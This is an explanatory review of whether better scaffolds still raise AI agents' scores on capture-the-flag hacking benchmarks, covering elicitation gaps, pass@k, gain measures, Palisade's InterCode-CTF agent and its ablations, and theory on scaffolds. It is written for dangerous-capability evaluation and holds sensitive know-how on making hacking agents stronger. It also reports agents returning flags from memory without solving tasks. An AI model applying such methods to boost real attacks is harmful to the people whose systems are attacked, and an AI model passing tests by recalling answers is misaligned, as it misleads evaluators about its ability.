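# Do Scaffolding Gains Shrink as AI Models Get Better at Hacking Tasks?

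## What a scaffold is and how its gain is measured

A language model takes in and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or connect to a server, so it cannot hack anything. Testing its hacking ability requires software that carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. This software is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the layer that connects a model to its environment by exposing tools, managing files, executing scripts and returning what happened. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and a score on a hacking test always measures the whole agent.

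Developers and governments use such scores to judge how dangerous a new model is. If a better scaffold would have raised the score, the test has understated the danger. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some find that simple agents match elaborate ones and that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds fades with newer models, while others keep finding large gains. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because "gain" has several meanings, and the same results can show it falling or rising depending on which meaning is used.

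### The loop and the flag

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs the same models under several scaffolds. They list many parts a scaffold can have, including tools such as a command line or a file editor, rules for what to keep when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up, prompts, pre-written guidance documents, calls to other models, self-criticism steps, and procedures for choosing among several answers. A plain agent has few of these. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, gave its hacking agents a command line, Python and a tool for submitting the answer. The evaluation group METR (2024) built a more elaborate scaffold, which generated eight candidate actions at every step and took the one that a separately trained model rated highest.

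The scaffold also includes limits on the number of rounds and attempts an agent gets. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model acts, the environment responds and the agent's memory grows, until the agent solves the task or reaches N rounds. The outer loop clears the memory and starts a new attempt, up to k times. N and k are easy to overlook because changing them hardly looks like engineering.

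Most hacking tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes these as puzzles in which the solver finds and exploits a weakness in a system to recover a secret string, the flag. The benchmark takes 40 tasks from four competitions. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Marking only requires checking whether the submitted string matches the flag.

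A common form of the inner loop is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model produces thoughts as well as actions. A thought only adds to the text the model reads at the next step. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation.

In an invented example, about as easy as these tasks get, a folder holds two files, and somewhere in them is a flag of the form flag{...}. The model first reasons that it should see what is there and issues a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and returns two names, readme.txt and diary.txt. On its second turn the model prints the readme, which says only "Caesar kept a diary." This suggests a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so on the third turn the model prints the diary. The diary is thousands of lines long, but the scaffold cuts off the output after 500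 characters, none of them useful. A weak model may now print the same file repeatedly. A better one reasons that a flag keeps its curly brackets even in cipher, searches for a bracket, and on the fourth turn gets back iodj{eoxh_whdsrw}. On the fifth turn it shifts each letter back three places and submits flag{blue_teapot}.

The 500-character limit is realistic. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) started from a baseline with that limit and ended with a plain agent that solved 95% of a beginners' benchmark. In the invented task, lifting the limit might let the weak model succeed but would not help the better one, which had already found a way around it. This is why one might expect scaffold gains to shrink as models improve. But if the scaffold had stopped every attempt after four turns, both models would have failed, despite the better model's ingenuity.

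A scaffold may raise a score for reasons its designers didn't intend. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success on household text games came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. The study used older models and didn't test hacking, so the result may not hold for CTFs, but it is still a reason to be careful about crediting a gain to a named part of a scaffold.

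### Elicitation and the gap it leaves

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that does a good deal of this work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists five techniques:

- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or breaking a task into parts
- access to tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
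- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best
- an agent scaffold that guides repeated refinement or decision-making
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another

AISI uses "scaffold" here to mean only the guiding structure. If the term covers everything around the model, all five techniques are scaffold changes. AISI cites research that estimates such techniques improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. This comparison uses the compute-equivalent gain, which *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* explains as the multiplier on training compute needed for the same performance.

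The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that the best feasible elicitation would give. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard for "feasible" at the amount of enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop. This means nobody can measure the gap directly. Finding a better scaffold proves that the gap was at least as large as the resulting improvement, but failing to find one proves little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. Its example is Project Naptime, in which Google researchers gave a model a new scaffold for exploiting software flaws. The model succeeded on 71% of the flaws in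 one attempt and on all of them in several. Meta's original test had reported 5%, according to Turtayev and colleagues.

Scaffolding gains matter to evaluators of dangerous capabilities because some arguments for releasing a model rest on what it cannot do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out such an argument for cyberattacks. Its template has developers document their elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. Attackers also have good reasons to improve on an evaluator's scaffold. Wei and colleagues point out that a successful break-in is usually obvious to the person attempting it and often profitable. Wei's team raised an agent's performance on a beginners' CTF set by more than 40% relative to the baseline, using eight GPU-hours and no outside help.

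METR proposed allowing for this by adding a safety margin to the measured score. To estimate how large the margin should be, it compared the gain from OpenAI's successive rounds of post-training on GPT-4 with the gain from METR's own later work on scaffolds. On a mixed set of 195 tasks, post-training added 26 percentage points and scaffolding added 8. The scaffolding gain was not statistically significant, and only two of the tasks were hacking tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence that scaffolds add little to a competently trained model.

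AISI addresses the problem with a checklist for researchers. They choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis in advance, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data, and report both negative and positive results in a common format. They also look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. Following the checklist shows that researchers looked hard for a better score, but not how much improvement they missed. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says its methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A scaffold tuned on last year's model may therefore be a poor test of this year's.

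### Two claims that are easily run together

The shrinking-gain claim is that low-effort scaffold changes add less as models improve. The near-ceiling claim is that published cyber scores are close to the best the models can do. People infer the second claim from the first, but that inference needs another premise.

In the diary example, suppose an evaluator tries a plain and an elaborate scaffold that both stop after four turns. The better model scores zero under both, so the scaffold gain is zero, even though one more turn would have solved the task. Comparing two scaffolds shows the effect of their differences but not of the limits they share. To support the near-ceiling claim, the evaluator must also show that at least one of the scaffolds is close to the best feasible one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the same point about token budgets, which limit how much text an agent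 may read and write before the test stops it. It treats a score that is still rising with the budget when the test ends as a lower bound on capability.

Published scores might also be near the ceiling even if elaborate scaffolds still add a great deal to the newest models, because the evaluators had used those scaffolds. Interpreting any published score therefore requires knowing how the evaluator obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test configuration.

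### Counting attempts: pass@k

Agents are erratic, and the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator. Run n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that succeed. Then

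pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. If an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is biased.

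They also note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of the k answers. A programmer usually has no such oracle, but a hacker often does, because obtaining the flag or the stolen file confirms that the attempt worked. Wei and colleagues restrict the argument to targets that an attacker can reset or copy. This excludes, for example, a login page that locks the account after a few failures, which allows only one real attempt.

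AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* names pass@k as the main statistic in the institute's pre-deployment tests, but k varies between evaluations. By Wei and colleagues' count, it was 3 in Cybench, 10 in the British and American institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's own report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores are therefore not directly comparable. Raising k is also a scaffold change, and it can increase scores substantially. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

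### Three measures of a gain

P is the plain agent's score and S is the score with the richer scaffold, both as fractions between 0 and 1. There are three common ways to state the gain.

- Points: S − P.
- Share of failures removed: (S − P) / (1 − P). Li and colleagues call this the normalised gain.
- Odds ratio: [S / (1 − S)] / [P / (1 − P)], that is, the odds of success with the richer scaffold divided by the odds without it.

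The table applies them to two invented models and two real ones. The data for the real models come from Li and colleagues, who measured the effect of adding "Skills", folders of expert instructions and scripts that the scaffold makes available to the model. The odds ratios for the real models are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | P | S | Points | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
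|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, weaker | 40% | 60% | 20 | 33% | 2.25 |
| Invented, stronger | 90% | 94% | 4 | 40% | 1.74 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | 1.94 |

Between the two invented models, the gain falls from 20 points to 4, while the share of failures removed grows from 33% to 40%. A paper could accurately report either trend. The comparison between the two real models also depends on the measure. Their gains are nearly equal in points, but the stronger model benefits more by share of failures removed, and the weaker model benefits more by odds ratio.

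Which measure is right depends on how one thinks a scaffold works. Percentage points suit someone who only wants to count solved tasks, but a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so gains in points must shrink near the top whatever the scaffold does. The share of failures removed treats the scaffold as preventing a certain fraction of failures. This measure is sensitive to broken tasks. If 4 tasks in 100 were impossible, going from 90% to 94% would remove four of the six avoidable failures, rather than four of ten. Wei and colleagues had to drop 10 unsolvable tasks from a set of 100. The odds ratio treats the scaffold as raising ability on a scale where points are harder to gain near either end than in the middle, which is why Gundlach and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds. None of the three measures helps much with small samples, since a gain of 4 points on a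 benchmark of 40 tasks is less than two tasks.

Scoring rules can also change the trend. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) also compared models with and without Skills. Under loose scoring, every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points. Under strict scoring, the gains ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 points, and the models that scored highest without Skills gained the most.

The choice of scaffolds matters at least as much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from a coding benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread falls from 20 points to 4.4, and it also falls on the other two measures. The 33.6% came from SWE-agent, an early scaffold with no counterpart among the Opus results, and its absence accounts for most of the apparent shrinkage. SWE-agent with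 added tools appears in both groups, at 49.0% and 73.2%. Compared with that version, the best alternative adds 4.6 points for the older model and 4.4 for the newer ones, which is almost no decline. As a share of failures, the gain rises from 9% to 16%. Some of the 4.4 points may come from the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Large effects also still appear elsewhere. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a comparison by Starace that *Mingbird* (2026) cites found that changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

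### What counts as cheap

The shrinking-gain claim is about changes that take little effort to build or little compute to run. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, concerns the effort of building. It proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that success rises steeply with the first few elements, such as a command line and a tool for reading and writing files, and then levels off, so that later work improves safety or convenience more than the completion rate.

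More engineering effort can make a scaffold cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. Going from one attempt to ten, by contrast, only requires changing a single number but can multiply the running cost by ten. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reports money, tokens, decision rounds and elapsed time for each run alongside the score, so readers can at least see what resources a gain required.

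Whether the shrinking-gain claim holds can depend on what "cheap" means. A larger token budget takes almost no engineering but costs a lot to run, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from it than older ones do. If "cheap" means requiring little engineering, that finding is direct evidence against the claim. If it means costing little money, larger budgets fall outside the claim and the finding doesn't contradict it, but the claim then covers much less of what a well-funded attacker could do.

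## How a plain agent reached 95% on a beginners' hacking benchmark

Between 2023 and the end of 2024, the best published score on the InterCode-CTF benchmark rose from 40% to 95%. The agent that reached 95% had a simpler design than the one it overtook, so the result looks like evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little. Turtayev and colleagues, who built the agent, concluded that earlier evaluators had badly underestimated their models.

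### From 40 tasks to 81

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework in which a model writes code, runs it in a sealed container and reads the result before its next step. Later that year, *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students. Two of the authors assembled the set in six hours, solving each task themselves in 3.5 minutes on average and the difficult ones in up to 15.

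GPT-4 had ten turns per task and solved 40 of the 100. It solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks but only 4 of the 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 that required exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. It never solved a task after its fourth turn. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small adjustments. The researchers concluded that language agents could not carry out multi-step security tasks "out-of-the-box".

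Google DeepMind published a lower score in 2024. Its Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 30%, according to Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the documentation for a public reimplementation of the test. The same page notes that DeepMind's main text mentions 19 excluded tasks, while its appendix lists 26. EnIGMA, an agent with custom tools for operating interactive programs, solved 72 of 100 later in 2024. That December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reported solving 81 of 85.

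These four results come from different models and three different sets of tasks, so the rise from 40% to 95% doesn't measure what scaffolds contributed. Palisade's own runs are more useful for that because some hold the model constant.

### What Palisade changed

Palisade started from an existing InterCode loop called "Try Again". The agent could take ten actions and saw only its last five commands, with the first 500 characters of each output. With one attempt at each of the 85 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40, GPT-4o solved 26, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 49. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43. Palisade gave o1-preview only one attempt because of the cost.

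The team then read the logs and fixed the problems they found. They gave the agent its complete history, raised the cap on each output to 3,500 characters, and raised the turn limit from 10 to 12 because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The ten-turn limit had made no visible difference to GPT-4 in 2023, when all its successes came within four turns, but it started to matter once agents made good use of their later turns.

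The next addition was structured output, a feature of GPT-4o that makes the model reply in a fixed format. This helped the agent write commands that ran and submit flags in the required form. An agent that knows the answer still scores zero if it gets the command wrong, so structured output could raise the score without teaching the model anything about hacking.

Palisade also moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, and installed the missing programs and Python packages that models had tried to use. One of these was a tool that competitors commonly use on cryptography puzzles, so the agent wasn't entirely plain, although it still worked through an ordinary command line. Palisade banned text editors and other interactive programs, the kind of software that EnIGMA's special tools were designed to handle.

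After these repairs, the team tried different ways of organising the agent's reasoning. In Plan&Solve, the scaffold listed the files in the folder, and the model wrote a plan, followed it, and planned again before the sixth turn. This beat the baseline, but ReAct, in which the model wrote a thought before every action, did better. ReAct solved 83% of the tasks with GPT-4o and ten turns.

The final design, ReAct&Plan, allowed 30 turns and had o1-preview write one plan before turn 12. GPT-4o did everything else. With up to five attempts per task, this agent solved 81 of 85 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues credit the plan and the extra turns with four more tasks. The earlier score of 83% is about 71 tasks, so six of the ten additional successes are unexplained. They probably came from repeated attempts, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 83%.

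Palisade also tried a more elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, on the tasks that remained unsolved. At each step the agent proposed five commands. The scaffold ran each one from the same starting point, by resetting the environment and replaying the history, and an evaluator kept the two most promising results. Tree of Thoughts did not beat ReAct&Plan. Palisade judged that the search added little on such straightforward tasks and that trying again with ReAct worked better.

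The runs that used only GPT-4o give the cleanest estimate of the scaffold gain. In the baseline scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts per task. In the final design, where it also wrote the plan, it solved 79 with only five. Its success rate rose by 42 percentage points, failures fell by 86%, and the odds of success rose about thirteenfold.

GPT-4o is the only model with a score in both the baseline and the final design, so the study cannot show whether the gain shrinks as models improve. o1-preview has a baseline score, but it never chose the actions in the final design. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, has a score only in the final design.

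### Taking the agent apart

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of the agent mattered. They started from the final agent, changed one thing at a time, and counted the tasks it still solved.

| Change to the final agent | Solved, of 85 | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| InterCode's original command parsing replaces structured output | 73 | 8 |
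| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No extra packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Switching to a weaker model lowered the score the most. Among the changes to the scaffold, removing structured output, a matter of formatting, caused the largest drop. Even then the agent solved 86% of the tasks, so no single part of the scaffold was indispensable.

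The smaller differences may be noise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that included 79 InterCode tasks. Two unnamed models attempted each task repeatedly. One model had both successes and failures on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57%. Taking the best of five attempts reduces some of this variation, but Palisade reports only one total for each version of its agent.

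By a rough calculation, a modified agent must lose at least six tasks for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if it gains none. If the change made no difference, each task on which the two agents' results differ would be equally likely to go either way. Five such tasks would all go the same way one time in 16, and six would do so one time in 32. Only using the weaker model and removing structured output reduced the number of solved tasks by more than five.

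The small losses also deserve less weight because Palisade chose its best agent as the starting point, and a best score is usually partly luck. The same agent, rerun unchanged, might well have solved 79 or 80 tasks, so a harmless change could look like a loss of one or two.

Removing one part at a time has another limitation that better statistics would not fix. It only shows what a part adds when all the others are present. If two parts do the same job, removing either may have little effect, even if removing both would greatly reduce performance. When Seah and colleagues removed an agent's Python tool, the models ran Python from the command line, and when they removed the command-line tool, the models ran shell commands from inside Python. Neither removal had a significant effect on the models' success rate. But without the Python tool, token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for one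 model and 120-fold for the other, so under a tight token budget the models might have failed many more tasks.

Palisade's agent may have had similar substitutes. With 30 turns, it could often have worked around a missing package, whereas ten might have been too few. The losses from removing or cutting back structured output, the extra turns, the plan, the packages and the long timeout add up to 21 tasks. The final agent solved 38 more tasks than the GPT-4o baseline with ten attempts. Overlap between parts could explain some of the difference, and so could the changes that the ablation never reversed, such as the complete history. To separate these effects, Palisade would have had to test combinations of parts. These five parts alone have 32 combinations, which would require 13,600 attempts at five per task.

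The ablation also never removes ReAct's thoughts, although the team calls ReAct its most significant improvement. The evidence is that scores rose when the team adopted it. In Yang and colleagues' original InterCode experiments with GPT-3.5, switching from the Try Again agent to ReAct raised the success rate on database queries from 47% to 59% but lowered it on command-line tasks from 47% to 21%. The comparison favored Try Again, which continued until the scorer confirmed success or its turns ran out, while the ReAct agent had to decide for itself when it had finished. Even so, the command-line result is a reason not to assume that ReAct helps every model on every task.

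### Did it really beat EnIGMA?

Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with EnIGMA's 72% and conclude that their simpler implementation did better. But EnIGMA's score covers all 100 tasks, while theirs leaves out 15: twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the agent to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%. If it solved all 15, it solved 57 of the remaining 85, or 67%. Its score on the 85 tasks is probably closer to 85%, since missing resources would have hampered EnIGMA as well.

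Palisade's lead on the shared tasks is therefore between 9 and 24 tasks. Dropping tasks cannot explain all of it, because 81 is more than 72 even if every excluded task counts as a failure. The exclusions weaken some of the more specific claims. For example, Palisade lists the exploitation of compiled programs among the categories it saturated, but its set kept only one of the four original tasks of that kind.

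Differences in attempts and models are harder to adjust for. Palisade's 81 allows five attempts per task, and the paper gives neither the model nor the number of attempts behind EnIGMA's 72. Either could change the score by as much as Palisade's nine-task lead. In Palisade's own baseline, going from one attempt to ten added 13 tasks for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-4o, and in the ablation, replacing GPT-4o with a smaller version lowered the count by 10. The ReAct agent that scored 83% solved about 71 tasks, which is within EnIGMA's possible range of 57 to 72. If that agent had only one attempt per task, the two designs may have been about equally good.

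Palisade showed that an agent can score very high on these tasks without EnIGMA's tools. The tools might still help, but testing that would require giving the same model the same tasks and number of attempts, once with the tools and once without.

### The possibility that the models remembered the answers

picoCTF is a public site, and a model may have seen its puzzles and solutions in training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious for two reasons. Their scores far exceeded earlier ones from somewhat similar agents, and an agent running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally made up flags that belonged to other tasks.

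They tested for this by telling the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, allowing it 12 turns for each. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they took as a sign that the tasks were easy. The other two took longer. The result is hard to interpret, because an agent that can solve a puzzle in two turns may do so even when told not to. The test could also understate the effect of memory, because a model that had read a published solution might remember the method but not the flag.

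In one unexplained case, the agent was working on Task 16 but used a web address from Task 54 and returned Task 54's flag. The authors could not determine how much of the benchmark was in the training data, but thought the evidence suggested that some of it was. They suggest that this may be why GPT models started with higher scores than Gemini. They still believed that the improvement from better scaffolding was real.

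That belief is reasonable but unproven. If the final agent solved all nine suspect tasks, removing them would leave it with 72 of 76, which is still 95%. Memory would also have helped GPT-4o in the baseline scaffold, so it can't easily explain why the same model solved 36 more tasks in a different scaffold. But a longer attempt with a plan gives the model more chances to recall a solution, which could account for some of the gain.

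*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models to read the records of six newer models on four benchmarks and look for a real attack before the flag appeared. On InterCode, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of its runs, and 64% of those recoveries followed a demonstrated attack. Agents seldom recovered the rest from memory. Across all four benchmarks, the judges found 151 cases in which the flag was exposed in the environment and 17 in which the agent remembered it or looked it up.

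Milner and colleagues did find one apparent case of recall on InterCode. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. The 64% probably makes InterCode look worse than it is, because the intended solution to a beginners' puzzle may be little more than opening the right file. They acknowledge that on trivial tasks a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut.

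### Under-elicited, then saturated

After their simple agent beat an elaborate one, Turtayev and colleagues wrote that the models' hacking abilities "remain underelicited" and that earlier studies had not reached the full extent of those abilities. As evidence, they cited the many tasks their agent solved in one or two turns and the steady rise in its score over a few weeks of work. Their conclusion is the opposite of the near-ceiling claim, although the simple agent's win might seem to support that claim.

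The evidence of under-elicitation is strong for GPT-4o. It would have scored 26 of 85 with the 2023 scaffold and one attempt, but could solve at least 79 tasks with a better scaffold and a few more attempts, an elicitation gap of at least 53 tasks. The evidence is less direct for the earlier published results. Palisade never ran Gemini, so DeepMind's 30% may partly reflect a weaker model. Palisade also didn't test the original GPT-4 in its improved scaffold, though allowing ten attempts in the old one added 13 tasks.

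This benchmark could not support the paper's claim that abilities remained under-elicited even after the agent scored 95%, because only four tasks were left to solve. The paper recommended that later studies use harder tests.

InterCode-CTF no longer separates the strongest models. In February 2026, Inspect Evals ran a simple agent with command-line and Python tools on 78 of the tasks. With one attempt at each task but up to three flag submissions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%. The difference is three tasks, well within the margin of error. A scaffold fault may have affected even these scores. In April, the maintainers replaced the default agent because it could repeat itself until it reached the message limit after a content filter blocked the model's reply. They don't report whether this made either model fail any tasks.

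A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, apparently scored 100% on InterCode-CTF with one attempt per task and a budget of two million tokens, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The figure comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm whose wider study of hacking ability involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

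The benchmark remains useful for weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test language models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. The two unnamed models in the government exercise also had room to improve, with success rates averaging about 68% and 57%. Two more structured prompts lowered those averages slightly, but the drops were not statistically significant.

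## Whether planning and checking steps matter less for stronger models

Palisade's agent lost only three of its 81 solved tasks when the team removed the planning step, a difference small enough to be chance. Many elaborate scaffolds consist largely of similar steps, which make the model write a plan, criticise its last action, back out of a failed approach or check an answer before submitting it. Developers have since trained models to do much of this unprompted in a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Telling such a model to plan may add nothing to what it would do anyway.

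This internalisation explanation predicts that planning and checking steps will lose value as models improve. Parts of a scaffold that add something from outside the model, such as an internet connection or a second attempt, may keep their value. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, better reasoning and more sophisticated scaffolds probably work together to raise performance. If so, a stronger model might make better use of a scaffold than a weaker one.

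### Can a model do its scaffold's work?

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this on very small models. They trained one with 0.68 million parameters to solve puzzles, then put it in a scaffold that searched for solutions by calling the model many times. In Sokoban, a game where the player pushes a box across a grid to a target, the scaffold kept a list of positions, picked the most promising one and tried the two moves the model rated highest. The researchers recorded these searches and trained a second model, the student, to write out the whole search by itself.

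Student models of the original size never matched the scaffolded model, no matter how many recorded searches they trained on or how long they trained. Larger students matched it, and the largest surpassed it. However, a student of the original size could match a much simpler scaffold, at least on puzzles like those in its training data. That scaffold, used for a task about nested brackets, only deleted the latest symbols when a checker found an error and had the model try again.

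Longer reasoning could also replace a scaffold. In another experiment, researchers trained versions of a model to evaluate arithmetic expressions with twenty operations, one operation at a time. Each version learned to write out a different number of steps and was tested with and without a scaffold. At every step, the scaffold drew 16 suggestions from the model and kept one that a perfect checker had confirmed. Every version scored well with the scaffold. Versions that had learned only a few steps did badly without it, but those that had learned 19 or 20 matched their scaffolded scores because they could do the whole calculation themselves. However, since even the versions that had learned few steps scored well with the scaffold, any improvement in the unaided model was bound to shrink the gain.

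Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a model can fail to absorb even a simple scaffold. Their example is a map of N computers joined by one-way connections, where the task is to determine whether someone who starts at computer s can reach computer t. With a scaffold, the model only has to look up single connections. The scaffold lists every computer that s connects to, adds every computer that those connect to, and continues until t appears or it finds no new computers. This takes at most N² lookups.

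Without the scaffold, the model must answer from the whole map. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The number of rounds of parallel work it does in one pass therefore does not grow with the length of the route from s to t. Anything it can compute in one pass falls within a class of problems called TC⁰. The reachability question is among the hardest in another class, NL, and theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer every such question in one pass, although a transformer can easily do every lookup.

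A short chain of thought doesn't remove this obstacle. Suppose the map takes n bits to write down, the model chooses from A different tokens, and its chain is about c log₂ n tokens long for some constant c. The number of possible chains is then

A^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ A)

which grows only as a fixed power of n. A network of fixed depth could in principle check all the possible chains in parallel, so writing one of them out adds nothing to the class of problems it can solve. The argument fails if the chain grows in proportion to n, because the number of possible chains then grows exponentially. The obstacle therefore concerns models that reason briefly. For a million-bit map, log₂ n is only about 20, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The theorem is about growth rates, however, and sets no limit for a map of any particular size.

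In ordinary computer use, too, agents struggle to combine steps that are easy one by one. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an agent carry out simple desktop subtasks one at a time, then merged up to six of them into a single instruction. Agents that received only the merged instruction succeeded on 18% of tasks at the lowest difficulty level, which had one subtask, and 4% at the highest. A scaffold that handed over one subtask at a time would remove some of that difficulty, as would a model that planned well. When the agent partly failed a subtask, the researchers rewrote its description to fit what the agent had achieved, so the steps may look easier in hindsight than they were.

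Gai's team repeated the test on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Their scaffold had the model write many solutions and then combine them in groups until one was left. With 85 calls to the model, the scaffold solved 43.6% of the problems, while the model alone solved about 31%. After training on records of these runs, the same model solved about 36% in a single pass. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such records did better than the scaffolded smaller model.

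The team also tried the scaffold on QED-Nano, a model trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. A version with 40 calls produced a detectable gain, but none of the versions with up to seven calls did. Training may have made the small scaffolds redundant while leaving room for the large one to help, which would fit the claim that only low-effort gains shrink. But the test problems came from the model's training collection, so it may have needed less help on them than it would on new ones.

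Most of these comparisons show that a larger model can do without the scaffold that a smaller one needed, but they don't measure how much the larger model would gain from a scaffold of its own, which someone evaluating a new model would need to know. None of the experiments involved hacking, where much of what a scaffold supplies is information that a model can't get by reasoning, such as how a server will reply to a particular request.

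### Less room to improve

A stronger model may also gain less because it fails less often. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AI models to build scaffolds for other models. Each builder was given 5% of the questions from four tests about what characters in a situation believe or want, and could write any prompts and code. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash.

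On average, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini-3.5-flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model gained more than twice as many percentage points (26.2 against 11.0), and it gained more with every builder. But the scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's failures, 51% for the weaker model and 46% for the stronger. Measured by odds ratio, the weaker model still gained more (3.1 against 2.1).

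The results for each test show where the difference came from.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | Gain in points | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | +39 | 49% | +42 |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | +28 | 75% | +9 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | +24 | 98% | −2 |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | +16 | 82% | −4 |

On BigToM, the two models had similar unaided scores and gained about the same amount. On the other tests, Gemini-3.5-flash started far ahead and either gained little or got worse. Across all the runs, the gain had a correlation of 0.75 with the headroom, the share of questions the unaided model got wrong. A model's general strength seems to have mattered less than how badly it did on the particular test. If that is also true of hacking, shrinking gains on an old benchmark are weak evidence about the gains on a new, harder one.

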